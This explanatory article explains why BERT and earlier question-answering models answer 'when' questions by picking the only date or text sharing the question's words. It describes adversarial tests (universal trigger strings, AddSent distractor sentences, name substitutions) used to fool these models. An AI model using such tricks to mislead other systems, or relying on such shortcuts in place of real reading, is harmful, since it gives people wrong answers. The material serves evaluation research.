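# Why BERT question-answering models pick the only date in a passage: type matching and lexical overlap

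## Extractive question answering, BERT and the passage with one date

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by marking a continuous stretch of text, called a span, in a passage supplied with the question. BERT, a language model that Google researchers described in 2018, did this well enough to pass the human score on a widely used benchmark. Yet many benchmark questions can be answered with rules much simpler than reading comprehension, and one of the simplest is to answer a "when" question by marking the only date in the passage. Most of the foundational experiments on such rules date from 2017 to 2023.

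Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, illustrate the rule with a question about when the Scholastic journal, a student magazine at the University of Notre Dame, came out. The one-sentence excerpt they print describes the magazine as "Begun as a one-page journal in September 1876", issued twice monthly, and claiming to be the oldest continuous collegiate publication in the United States. The answer is September 1876.

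To connect the date to the publication in the question, a reader has to recognize that "come out" in the question means the same as "begun" in the passage, although they share no words. The reader also has to recognize that "Scholastic journal" in the question and "Scholastic magazine" and "one-page journal" in the passage all refer to the same publication, which linguists call coreference.

None of that work is necessary to get the answer right. September 1876 is the only time expression in the excerpt that could answer a "when" question ("twice monthly" gives a frequency), so a rule that links "when" to dates will find it. This shows that such a rule would be enough, but it isn't evidence that any particular model follows the rule, because other methods could produce the same answer.

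### SQuAD and its two scores

The sentence about the Scholastic comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from Wikipedia. It holds 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. Crowdworkers wrote the questions with the paragraph in front of them and highlighted each answer in the text. Dates make up 8.9% of the answers in the development set, which researchers use to check a model while building it.

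In SQuAD, any span in the passage could be the answer, and there is no list of options to choose from. The 28-word Scholastic sentence contains 28 × 29 / 2 = 406 spans, and a 200-word paragraph contains 20,100. Random guessing matched a reference answer only 1.3% of the time on the test set, even though Rajpurkar and colleagues limited the guesses to grammatical phrases. However, a rule that keeps only dates can cut the 406 spans to one or two without any understanding of what happened on the date.

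Two measures score the answers, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of predictions that are identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the predicted words that are in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference words that are in the prediction:

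F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "September 1876" and a model marks "in September 1876". Exact match is 0. Two of the three predicted words are right, so precision is 2/3. The prediction includes both reference words, so recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (5/3) = 0.8. A model that marks only "1876" gets precision 1, recall 1/2 and an F1 of about 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the evaluation takes the best F1 among them. The score for the dataset is the average over all questions.

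Partial credit is useful because correct answers can differ slightly in wording. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against those of the others, people reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set, and most of the mismatches came from extra or missing words that didn't change the meaning. Both measures score only the answer, not how the model found it, so a model that worked through the coreference and a model that looked for a date would both get full marks for "September 1876".

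### How BERT marks a span

BERT stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it in two stages. The first, pretraining, used about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The model had to predict hidden words and tell whether one stretch of text followed another. For the prediction task, the researchers selected 15% of the tokens, the words and word pieces the model works with. The second stage, fine-tuning, trained the model further on examples of one task, here questions with marked answers. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and the larger one has 24 layers and 340 million.

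For question answering, the input is one sequence made up of a special classification token, the question, a separator token and the passage, in that order. Each token enters the network as a vector, or list of numbers, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the question or the passage.

Each layer then updates these vectors by self-attention, which computes for every token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the sequence. The weights depend on the vectors themselves. Since the question and passage share one sequence, information passes between them in every layer. The vector at "1876" can therefore reflect that it follows the name of a month, that "begun" appears a few words earlier, and that the question opens with "when". The last layer outputs one vector for each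 token, written T_i for the token at position i, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base.

Bidirectional attention matters here because the date comes before the name of the magazine in the Scholastic sentence. A network that could only look left would form its vector for "September" without any information from "Scholastic magazine" in the passage. For comparison, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right model without the task of judging whether one text followed another. Its F1 on SQuAD was 77.8, against 87.9 for a bidirectional model also trained without that task.

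Up to this point nothing is specific to marking answers. Fine-tuning adds just two new vectors, a start vector S and an end vector E, each as long as T_i. That makes 1,536 new numbers in BERT-base, although fine-tuning also adjusts all the old ones. The score of a token as the start of the answer is the dot product S·T_i: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

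P_start(i) = exp(S·T_i) / Σ_j exp(S·T_j)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens of the passage. The same formula with E in place of S gives the probability that a token is the end. For a span that starts at i and ends at j, the score is

S·T_i + E·T_j, with j not before i

and the model returns the span with the highest score.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each of the 28 words in the Scholastic sentence is one token. The start score is 6 at "September", 2 at "1876" and 0 everywhere else, and the end score is 6 at "1876", 2 at "September" and 0 everywhere else. The start probability of "September" is exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(2) + 26), or about 0.92, and the end probability of "1876" is the same. The span "September 1876" scores 6 + 6 = 12, while "September" alone and "1876" alone each score 8. A span from "September" to the end of the sentence scores 6.

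During fine-tuning the model sees the correct start and end, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of those two positions:

loss = −log P_start(correct start) − log P_end(correct end)

With the numbers above the loss is about 0.16. It would be zero if both probabilities were 1.

These formulas do not depend on why a token has a high score. The loss uses only the correct start and end positions and their probabilities, so it has no term for whether the network connected "come out" with "begun" and no penalty for ignoring the rest of the sentence. The gradient for each start score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct start, so it does not reflect the reason for the score either. If the vector at "September" scores highly because it belongs to a date and the question says "when", the loss falls by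 as much as it would if the same score came from the full chain of reasoning. The output layer does not require that reasoning, although the hidden layers can carry it out.

The method worked very well by the measures of the time. Devlin and colleagues' best BERT system, an ensemble of seven models trained with some extra data, reached 87.4% exact match and 93.2% F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set. The leaderboard listed human performance at 82.3% and 91.2%. A single BERT-base model reached 88.5% F1 on the development set.

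Every SQuAD 1.1 question has an answer in its passage, and the model always returns its best span, even a poor one. SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the passage does not answer. For these, Devlin and colleagues used the classification token to represent "no answer". If C is the token's final vector, the score for abstaining is S·C + E·C, and the model gives an answer only when the best span beats that score by more than a threshold, which they set on the development data. This lets the model reject the only date in a passage. But the decision still depends on comparing two scores, and we still can't tell from the formula what produced them.

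### Type matching and lexical overlap

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the layout changed. An ordinary test set could not have exposed this, because it came from the same source as the training set and had the same regularity. A test set full of passages with one date has the same weakness.

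For reading comprehension, Lai and colleagues stress that a shortcut uses only part of the evidence. Combined with the earlier idea, this makes a shortcut in question answering a rule that uses only part of the evidence, gives the right answer on most benchmark questions, and fails when a question needs the intended reasoning.

Picking the only date is a case of type matching, which means choosing a span because its type fits the question word, such as a date for "when", a person for "who" or a place for "where". Lai and colleagues call it question word matching. Any span of the right type is a candidate, whether or not it is the answer. When there is only one candidate, type matching can select it without any words shared between the question and the passage. For example, if the question about the Scholastic sentence were "When did the bakery close?", type matching would still select September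 1876.

Lexical overlap consists of the words that the question and the passage share, and the overlap shortcut picks an answer near them. Lai and colleagues call this shortcut simple matching. They treat a question as solvable by it if more than 75% of the question's content words appear unchanged in the sentence with the answer, and as unsolvable by it if fewer than 25% do. The Scholastic question falls in between if its content words are "Scholastic", "journal" and "come", because two of the three are in the sentence. The rule that picks the only date does not use this overlap.

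Lexical overlap isn't enough on its own either, because it only helps locate the relevant part of the passage, and the model still has to choose a span within it. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on hand-designed features. It found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, but its F1 was only 51.0%. Its F1 on date questions was 72.1%, and they note that there are usually only a few plausible candidates for dates.

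Lexical overlap is useful when a passage contains several candidate answers, as the full Scholastic paragraph does. Lai and colleagues print an excerpt in which September 1876 is the only date. The full SQuAD paragraph, available in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, *squad ai4bharat ben tel train*, has three more dates after the sentence about the magazine (1987, 2003 and Spring 2008), each for the launch of another student publication. These dates are distractors, spans that fit a shortcut but do not answer the question.

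The original question, in the version of SQuAD on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, is "When did the Scholastic Magazine of Notre dame begin publishing?" Type matching leaves four candidate dates. The words "Scholastic" and "magazine" come right after one of them, so lexical overlap can pick out that date without any understanding of what began when. Another question on the same paragraph is about the year the student paper Common Sense began publication, and the answer is 1987. A rule based only on the expected answer type, a date, would have to give both questions the same answer.

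Many authors treat the two rules as one, sometimes on purpose. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, built a small question-answering network around a single "context/type matching heuristic": the answer should have the expected type and be surrounded by many words from the question. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, separated the rules more. They looked for questions with only one candidate of the right type, although their heuristic also used word patterns around the answer, and they separately counted questions whose answer is in the sentence most similar to the question. The survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, describes the reading-comprehension shortcut as overlap between question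 and passage, and its list of typical biases omits answer type.

The difference matters in practice because the two rules fail under different changes. If a second date is added to the passage, type matching can no longer decide between the dates, though overlap may still find the answer. A model that picks the only date would still do so if the question were reworded to share nothing with the passage, as long as it still began with "when", even though overlap could no longer help.

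## How a model picks the only candidate of the right type

For the question "When did Luther graduate?", a model that relies only on type matching looks for a date. If the passage contains just one, the model picks it without using the words "Luther" or "graduate".

"When" and "who" indicate the expected answer type by themselves, but with "what" and "which" the type depends on the noun that follows, as in "what year". The simplest model in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* uses the question word, or the first noun phrase after "what" or "which", as its description of the answer. The paper reports that this is correct for most questions.

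Researchers usually find the candidates in a passage with a named-entity recognizer, software that labels people, places, dates and numbers. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) count a question as solvable by type matching if its answer is a named entity and the passage contains no other entity of the same type. If the passage does contain another, the question is an anti-shortcut example, meaning that the shortcut does not answer it. They leave out questions whose answers aren't named entities. The count depends on the software's labels. If it labeled "twice monthly" in the Scholastic sentence as a date, that excerpt would have two candidates instead of one.

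BERT has no such recognizer and no list of candidates, so type matching would appear as high scores for dates and low scores for everything else whenever the question starts with "when".

### The Luther question with one date and with two

The same simple model is useful for a worked example because it keeps type apart from context. A span from word s to word e gets the score

g(s, e) = g_type(s, e) + g_context(s, e)

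The type score compares the type phrase, here "when", with the span and the five words on either side of it. The context score depends on how many words near the span also occur in the question. A softmax over all the spans turns the scores into probabilities. The type phrase is the only part of the question that g_type uses, so each span in a passage gets the same type score for "When did Luther graduate?" as for "When did Luther marry?"

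Suppose the passage is "Luther completed his degree in 1506." The sentence, its date and the scores below are invented. The six words form 21 spans. The type score is 6 for "1506" and 0 for the other 20 spans, and the context score is 0 for all 21. The probability of "1506" is then exp(6) / (exp(6) + 20), or about 0.95.

Suppose the context counts against the date, with a score of −1. The total for "1506" falls to 5 and its probability to 0.88, but it stays ahead of every other span until its context score drops to −6. The rest of the question can therefore make the model less confident without changing its answer.

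This does no harm if the question is about Luther's graduation. If the question is "When did Luther marry?", the passage doesn't contain the answer, but "1506" is the only date and still has a type score of 6, so the model again returns it with a high probability.

Adding an earlier date gives "Luther enrolled in 1501 and completed his degree in 1506," which has 55 spans, two of them with a type score of 6. With the context scores at 0, each date has a probability of about 0.47, so type matching alone doesn't favor either one. A context score of 1 for "1506" would raise its probability to 0.71, against 0.26 for "1501." Adding the point to "1501" instead would swap the two probabilities.

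More question words appear within five words of 1501 than of 1506, because "Luther" is close to 1501 and "graduate" doesn't appear in the passage. To answer 1506, the model has to connect "graduate" with "completed his degree", which it didn't need to do when 1506 was the only date.

BERT's layers mix a word's type and context into one vector instead of adding two separate scores, so the example shows how the rule behaves, not how BERT computes an answer.

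### FastQA, a network that learned the combined rule

The model in the example, which has the rule built in, reached 43.8% exact match and 56.2% F1 on the SQuAD development set. The same researchers also built FastQA, a network that can learn the rule but doesn't have to. It reads the passage in both directions with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that processes words in order. Each passage word comes with two extra numbers that reflect whether that word or a similar one occurs in the question. A weighted average of the question's word vectors then helps score the start and end of the answer.

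FastQA lacks the layer that most of its competitors used to compare the question and the passage word by word, but it still reached 77.1% F1 on the SQuAD test set. The best competing single model on the leaderboard at the end of 2016 reached 77.9%.

One of the researchers' comparisons gives a rough idea of how much each half of the rule contributes. A version without the two extra numbers scored 58.2% F1 on the development set. It still had the question vector, so it could learn what type of answer to expect, but it had no direct signal about shared words. Adding a single yes-or-no mark for those words raised F1 to 71.8%. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two halves, since the question vector can carry more than the answer type, but it suggests that type alone wasn't enough to answer many SQuAD questions.

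The researchers then checked FastQA's answers by hand. Of 50 correct answers, they judged that 44 (88%) fit the rule of picking a span of the right type near the question's words. Of 55 errors, they attributed about 35 (64%) to simply applying the same rule. The errors are better evidence that FastQA uses the rule, because a model that understood the passage would also get most of the 44 right. Both samples are small, and the researchers were judging a rule they had proposed themselves.

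In one error, the question asked for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno, and the passage gave July 8, 1905 for the record high and January 6, 1913 for the record low. Both dates come right after the words "set on". The researchers attribute errors like this to the model ignoring punctuation and conjunctions, in this case the "while" that separates the two records.

Another error shows that a model can distinguish answer types only roughly. When the question was which religion the Yuan discouraged to support Buddhism, FastQA selected "Tibetan" instead of the correct answer, Taoism.

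### Training on one candidate and testing on several

A hand check can only show whether an answer is consistent with a rule. Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, tested models more directly by controlling their training data. They selected SQuAD questions whose answer was a date and whose passage contained only one date, trained models on these questions, and tested the models on other date questions whose passages contained several dates. They did the same for numbers and for people. Each training and test set had roughly 1,000 questions.

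With extra dates in the passage, a model that had learned only to mark a date would find the right one only by chance, while a model that had learned to use the whole question should still find it.

Lewis and Fan compared three question-answering models, BiDAF, QANet and their own GQA, with two methods that ignore the question. One picks the first candidate of the right type in the passage. The other is the part of GQA that estimates how likely each span is to be an answer. The table gives exact match in percent.

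| Method | Dates | Numbers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate in the passage | 34.6 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| GQA without the question | 35.6 | 37.2 | 32.6 |
| BiDAF | 35.4 | 33.0 | 30.1 |
| QANet | 40.0 | 32.0 | 30.3 |
| GQA | 64.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 |

On dates, BiDAF beat a rule that always takes the first date by less than one point, and did slightly worse than a model that was not given the question. QANet beat the first-date rule by about five points. On numbers and people, both networks scored below GQA without the question, so having the full question hardly helped them choose an answer.

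Each training set in this experiment contained only one type of answer, so a model trained on dates could learn to mark a date whatever the question was, without even using the word "when". The result therefore shows that these networks neglected the rest of the question when training gave them no need for it, but not that they had learned to link "when" to dates.

The other problem is that the training sets were small, about 1% of SQuAD. Lewis and Fan did not train the same networks on 1,000 questions with several candidates each, so we can't tell how much of the weakness came from the small amount of data.

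### Scoring an answer by how well it explains the question

GQA did much better because of the way it uses the question. BiDAF and QANet estimate the probability of an answer given the question and the passage. GQA works in the other direction. It takes a possible answer and estimates how likely the question would be if that were the answer. With q for the question, a for the answer and c for the passage, its training loss is

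loss = −log p(a | c) − Σ_t log p(q_t | a, c, q_0 … q_(t−1))

The first term of the loss is for the answer given only the passage. The second sums the loss for each question word, given the answer, the passage and the earlier words of the question. To answer a question q about a passage c, the model picks the span a with the highest value of p(q | a, c) × p(a | c).

Suppose the two dates in the Luther passage start with the same probability, and the words "When did Luther" are equally likely for each. Suppose also that the word "graduate" has a probability of 0.02 if the answer is 1506 and 0.002 if it is 1501 (these numbers are also invented). Multiplying the probabilities gives a result ten times larger for 1506, so its probability is about 0.91 if these are the only two candidates.

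Training on single-date passages can still teach the model this difference. Even when the answer is obvious, the word "graduate" adds −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss, and the model can reduce that only by getting better at predicting the word. An ordinary loss on the answer alone is close to zero when the answer is obvious, so further training on it changes the model little.

Lewis and Fan illustrate this with a SQuAD question about which Bond producer would not confirm that a film had been changed to suit the Mexican authorities. The passage names one producer, Michael G. Wilson, and says he denied it. An ordinary model can find the producer and ignore everything else. To predict the words of the question, a model has to connect "denied" with "would not confirm" and work out what he denied.

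The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to score the whole question once for every possible answer. GQA does this for the 250 spans it ranks as most likely without using the question. With only 10 spans, its exact match on the full SQuAD development set fell from 76.8% to 55.7%. GQA also needed a second stage of training, in which it learned to assign the question a higher probability with the correct answer than with other plausible ones. Without that stage, its exact match was 72.3%.

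GQA used language models pretrained on a large body of Wikipedia text, so some of its advantage over BiDAF and QANet on the biased data could have come from those models rather than from its loss function.

### BERT on the same biased questions

BiDAF and QANet came before BERT and lacked its pretraining, so their results don't show whether a network that starts with much more knowledge of language would use the rest of the question even when the training data doesn't require it.

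*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT-base on Lewis and Fan's data, trained with its usual loss on the answer position. In the original set-up, BERT-base reached 67.1% exact match on dates, slightly above GQA and far above BiDAF and QANet. It also beat GQA on people (66.0%) but not on numbers (46.6%). This suggests that a model can do better than guessing among the dates without generating the question.

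Their main experiment is less favorable to BERT. Lewis and Fan had set aside no development questions, which researchers use to adjust a model and decide when to stop training, so Welbl and colleagues used 40% of the test questions for this and tested on the other 60%. BERT-base reached only 48.9% on dates, 55.9% on people and 38.7% on numbers.

The drop from 67.1% to 48.9% on dates is large for a change of this kind, and the researchers don't explain it. They had no separate development questions, so they may have used the test questions to make decisions about training, which would have inflated the 67.1% figure.

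As a control, they also pooled all the questions, shuffled them and divided them into new sets of the same sizes, so that the training and test sets had the same mix of passages with one candidate and passages with several. BERT-base reached 73.2% on dates, 24 points more than after biased training. That gap probably overstates how much biased training lowered accuracy, because the shuffled test set included passages with a single date, which are easier.

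Shinoda and colleagues found a similar pattern with more data. They trained BERT-base on 5,000 SQuAD questions that each had a single candidate of the right type. The model scored clearly higher on new questions of the same kind than on questions with several candidates. Any model would show some of that difference, since having more candidates leaves more room for error.

BERT-base stayed further above the level of the first-date rule than BiDAF, which fell almost to it. But BERT-base still had trouble choosing between dates after training on passages that never required a choice.

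### Changing the question and keeping the passage

Another way to test for type matching is to change a question's meaning without changing its type. A model that uses only the type should give the same answer.

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* describes giving models only the first few words of each question, though questions average 12.2 tokens across the datasets. On QAngaroo, whose questions are database entries with a blank to fill in, models could sometimes answer from the first token alone. That token names the relation, such as country of citizenship, so it reveals the type of the answer.

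Nobody would ask a question cut down to "when?", and it's unclear what a good model should do with it, so Welbl and colleagues used complete questions. They took a BERT-large model that was trained on SQuAD 2.0 and can decline to answer, and replaced names in the questions with other names of the same kind. They counted a replacement as successful when the model gave the same answer with a higher probability. They call this failure to react to the changed question undersensitivity.

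In one case, a question about when the United States withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord was changed to ask about Tuvalu. The model kept its original answer, although the new question needs a different answer or has none in the passage. In another case, BERT was asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after a Spanish attack, and it answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When "Fort Caroline" was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer", it gave the same answer with a probability of 99%.

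The researchers found at least one such replacement for 54.7% of the questions that the model had answered, using their largest search. They read a sample of 100 successful cases and judged that 84% of the changed questions were well formed and called for a different answer or none. A smaller search, limited to one replacement, succeeded for 34% of answered questions in SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, and 70% in SQuAD 1.1.

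These percentages describe the worst case the search could find. The largest search allowed up to six replacements and 7,680 tries per question, so a randomly chosen name would fool the model much less often.

It is also hard to tell which shortcut is responsible. The question about Tuvalu still begins with "when" and still contains "withdraw" and "Bretton Woods Accord", so a model that relied on those later words would keep its answer too.

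The best sign that type plays a part is that "what" questions made up 56.4% of the questions that resisted the search but only 42.1% of those that didn't. The word "what" gives little information about the type of the answer, so a model has to rely more on the rest of the question. Welbl and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it separately.

Questions and passages can fail to match without any deliberate attack. *A Talker Ensemble* (2018), a paper on the University of Wrocław's entry in a chatbot competition, reports that FastQA often gave nonsensical answers when the text was off topic. Its training on SQuAD 1.1 had never required it to check whether a passage contained the answer. The team trained a version that rejected 87% of the unsuitable passages, but its F1 on SQuAD fell to 58%, and they left the feature out. Their examples weren't specifically about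 dates, but the same problem arises when a "when" question is paired with a passage whose only date belongs to another event.

### Adding a date to the passage

The opposite test is to keep the question and add a candidate. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) chose an arbitrary date unrelated to the questions and used an automatic search to find a few words to put around it. They placed this same short string at the start of the passage for all 713 "when" questions in the SQuAD development set. BiDAF answered with exactly the inserted date 44.0% of the time.

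The string also worked, though less well, on models not used in the search. QANet chose the date for 20.8% of the questions, and a version of BiDAF with pretrained, context-dependent word representations chose it for 31.4%. When the researchers changed the date but kept the surrounding words, the rate for BiDAF was 45.3%, so the particular date hardly mattered.

Inserting the date without the surrounding words was much less effective, so adding one more candidate to the passage was often not enough to change the answer. The researchers also surrounded the inserted answers with words that commonly appear next to real answers of each type. The best of these strings did only slightly better than the inserted answer alone, so simple word associations can't explain the whole effect.

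Wallace and colleagues tested the question's role by cutting every question down to its question word. BiDAF then chose the inserted answer for 100% of the "when," "who" and "where" questions. It picked the inserted date even in passages that had dates of their own, where any of those dates would also have been a reasonable answer to "When?"

When the question was reduced to the word "when", BiDAF always chose the inserted date. Including the rest of the question prevented this in 56% of cases. Wallace and colleagues did not run this test on BERT.

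## How a model matches question words to nearby text

When a passage contains several dates, type matching can't distinguish between them. Under the overlap shortcut, the answer is the span of the right type inside the sentence or short stretch of text most like the question. Like type matching, this rule describes a model's answers, not how BERT computes them.

### Three measures on a passage with two dates

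Researchers measure the likeness between a question and a piece of text in several ways. Here is an invented passage to try three of them on:

"The army left the port to the rebels in 1911. The army lost control of the railway in 1913."

The question is "When did the army leave the port to the rebels?"

One measure of lexical overlap is the share of the question's content words that appear in a sentence. Content words carry meaning on their own, unlike function words such as "the" and "did". The question has four: "army", "leave", "port" and "rebels". The first sentence contains three of them, or 75%. Its "left" doesn't count as a match because it is a different form of "leave". The second sentence contains only "army", or 25%.

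Another measure is the longest shared n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. The question shares the five-word run "the port to the rebels" with the first sentence, but only "the army" with the second.

Another method is to count the words from each date to the nearest content word in the same sentence that matches one in the question. "Rebels" is two words before 1911, while the nearest match to 1913 is "army", seven words before it.

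All three measures rank 1911 first, which is correct. Suppose the question is instead "When did the army lose control of the harbor?" The answer is still 1911, since leaving the port to the rebels meant losing control of it, but the measures now rank 1913 first.

| Measure | First wording, 1911 | First wording, 1913 | Paraphrase, 1911 | Paraphrase, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content words in the sentence | 75% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
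| Longest shared n-gram | 5 words | 2 words | 2 words | 3 words |
| Distance to nearest content word | 2 words | 7 words | 8 words | 5 words |

To recognize the correct paraphrase, a reader has to know that a port is a harbor and notice that a railway isn't, but neither fact affects the counts. Treating "lose" and "lost" as the same word would raise the wrong sentence's share to 75%.

The first two measures also can't distinguish between dates in the same sentence. If "and" joined the passage's two sentences, both dates would get the same sentence score, and only distance could tell them apart.

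*Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2021) shows a similar error in SQuAD. A passage about the manufacturer Foxconn says that several workers committed suicide in 2010 and that another employee killed himself in 2009. The question asks in what year Chinese Foxconn employees killed themselves. BERT chose 2009, but the reference answer is 2010.

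Counting only identical words would have favored 2010, because the sentence with that date shares the name "Foxconn" with the question. BERT's error is consistent with looser matching, in which the model links "kill" in the question to "killed" in the passage. A single error can't establish that this was the cause.

Shinoda and colleagues also measured overlap as the share of all question words, including function words, that occur anywhere in the passage. This gives one score per question, so it can't be used to distinguish between dates, but it can be used to sort questions by how much word matching could help. On their development set, BERT-base had an F1 of 81.1 on questions with an overlap of 0.3 or less and 88.4 on the rest. On their test set the gap was smaller, 82.0 against 84.8.

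BERT-base still does well on most questions with little lexical overlap. One of them asks when the BBC first changed studios. The passage has three dates, and the correct one, February 1934, is in a sentence about the studio moving "to larger quarters". BERT gave that date even though the name "BBC" is in the sentence with the 1932 date.

### Distractors built from the question

To find out how far models depend on overlap, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The question and the correct answer stay the same. Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

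1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word relations, and replaces names and numbers with nearby words in a set of word vectors. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list covering 26 types. In this case it is "Central Park".
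3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others remove versions that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the real answer.

AddSent then tests the model on every approved version of the sentence and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, adds one approved sentence at random, without running the model first. AddSent therefore measures the model's worst result in up to five attempts, while AddOneSent is closer to measuring how it handles an ordinary misleading sentence.

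For a "when" question, the fake answer is a date, so a passage that had one date now has two. The added date is in a sentence that shares much of the question's wording.

One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage gives John Elway, and a version of BiDAF that combines several networks answered correctly. Jia and Liang then added this sentence to the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model changed its answer to Jeff Dean, although the number, game and edition in the added sentence don't match the question.

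Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set. The models' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent and to about 46.6 with AddOneSent. Every model's score fell with AddSent. The best model on the original questions, an ensemble called ReasoNet, fell from 81.1 to 39.4, and the most resistant, the single-model version of Mnemonic Reader, fell from 78.5 to 46.6. Jia and Liang had developed the method using only four of the models, so they hadn't tuned it to the other twelve.

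This fall would mean little if the added sentences also confused people, so Jia and Liang gave each question to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 with AddSent and 89.2 with AddOneSent. The AddSent figure exaggerates the effect on people because it counts the worst of up to five attempts, and people make occasional mistakes anyway. When people answered correctly on the original passage but wrongly on the altered one, they chose something from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time.

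That figure was 96.6% for the four models Jia and Liang studied most closely. They also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could count as an answer.

"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" uses the term overstability for a model's failure to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. In the paper's example, a model may treat a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881, even though the changed name and digit make them different events.

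Two patterns in the results suggest that shared words matter. The question shared a run of four words with the original passage in 41.5% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes and 21.0% of its failures, so the model seems to pick the real answer more often when the original passage closely matches the question's wording. The distractor also fooled the model less often on short questions. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, so the distractor for a short question may share few words with it.

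Each distractor also contains a fake answer of the right type, so the distractors don't isolate the effect of overlap. Two further attacks help separate overlap from type matching. AddAny searches for any ten words, drawn from common English words and the question, that mislead the model. The result is usually gibberish full of question words, and it cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words and left the average at 46.1.

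Access to the question's words therefore made the attack far stronger. But scores still fell by almost 30 points without them, so these models had other weaknesses too.

### BERT on the same distractors

Later researchers ran the test on BERT. *QAInfomax* (Yeh and Chen, 2019) reports scores for BERT-base and several earlier models, and *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) reports them for BERT-large. The table gives F1 scores for models trained on ordinary SQuAD data.

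| Answered by | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| QANet | 83.8 | 45.2 | 55.7 |
| GQA | 83.7 | 47.3 | 57.8 |
| BERT-base | 88.5 | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| BERT-large | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

BERT-large lost a third of its F1 with AddSent, an improvement on BiDAF, which lost more than half. But its gap behind people grew from about one point on the original questions to 18 points with a single random distractor. This comparison with people is approximate because BERT-large's original score covers the whole development set, while the human score covers only a sample of it. The BERT-base figures are the best of at least three training runs.

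GQA beat QANet by almost 25 points after training on passages with one date, but by only about two points with AddSent. A method that helps against type matching may therefore not help much when a distractor also copies the question's words.

Models that score higher on ordinary questions usually score higher on these too. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares many SQuAD models and finds a roughly linear relation between the two scores, though with more scatter than when the new questions come from ordinary text. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) likewise judged BERT and two of its successors more robust than recurrent networks but still fragile.

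KAR, a model that draws on WordNet, is an exception. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, it scored only 83.5 F1 on the original questions but 72.3 on AddOneSent, slightly above BERT-large. AddSent also takes its antonyms from WordNet, so part of KAR's advantage may be specific to this test.

### Distance to the nearest shared word

AddSent changes the passage. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, changed the training data instead, to see whether BERT learns where answers usually are in relation to shared words. For an answer that runs from word s to word e, a shared word at position j has the relative position

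- j − s if it comes before the answer
- 0 if it is inside the answer
- j − e if it comes after the answer

The relative position of the answer, d, is the distance in words from the answer to the nearest passage word that also appears in the question. It is negative when that word comes before the answer, so a d of −2 means that the nearest shared word is two words before the answer. Function words count as shared words. In one example, the question asks "in what year" Notre Dame first granted doctorates and the passage has "in 1924", so d is −1 because both contain "in".

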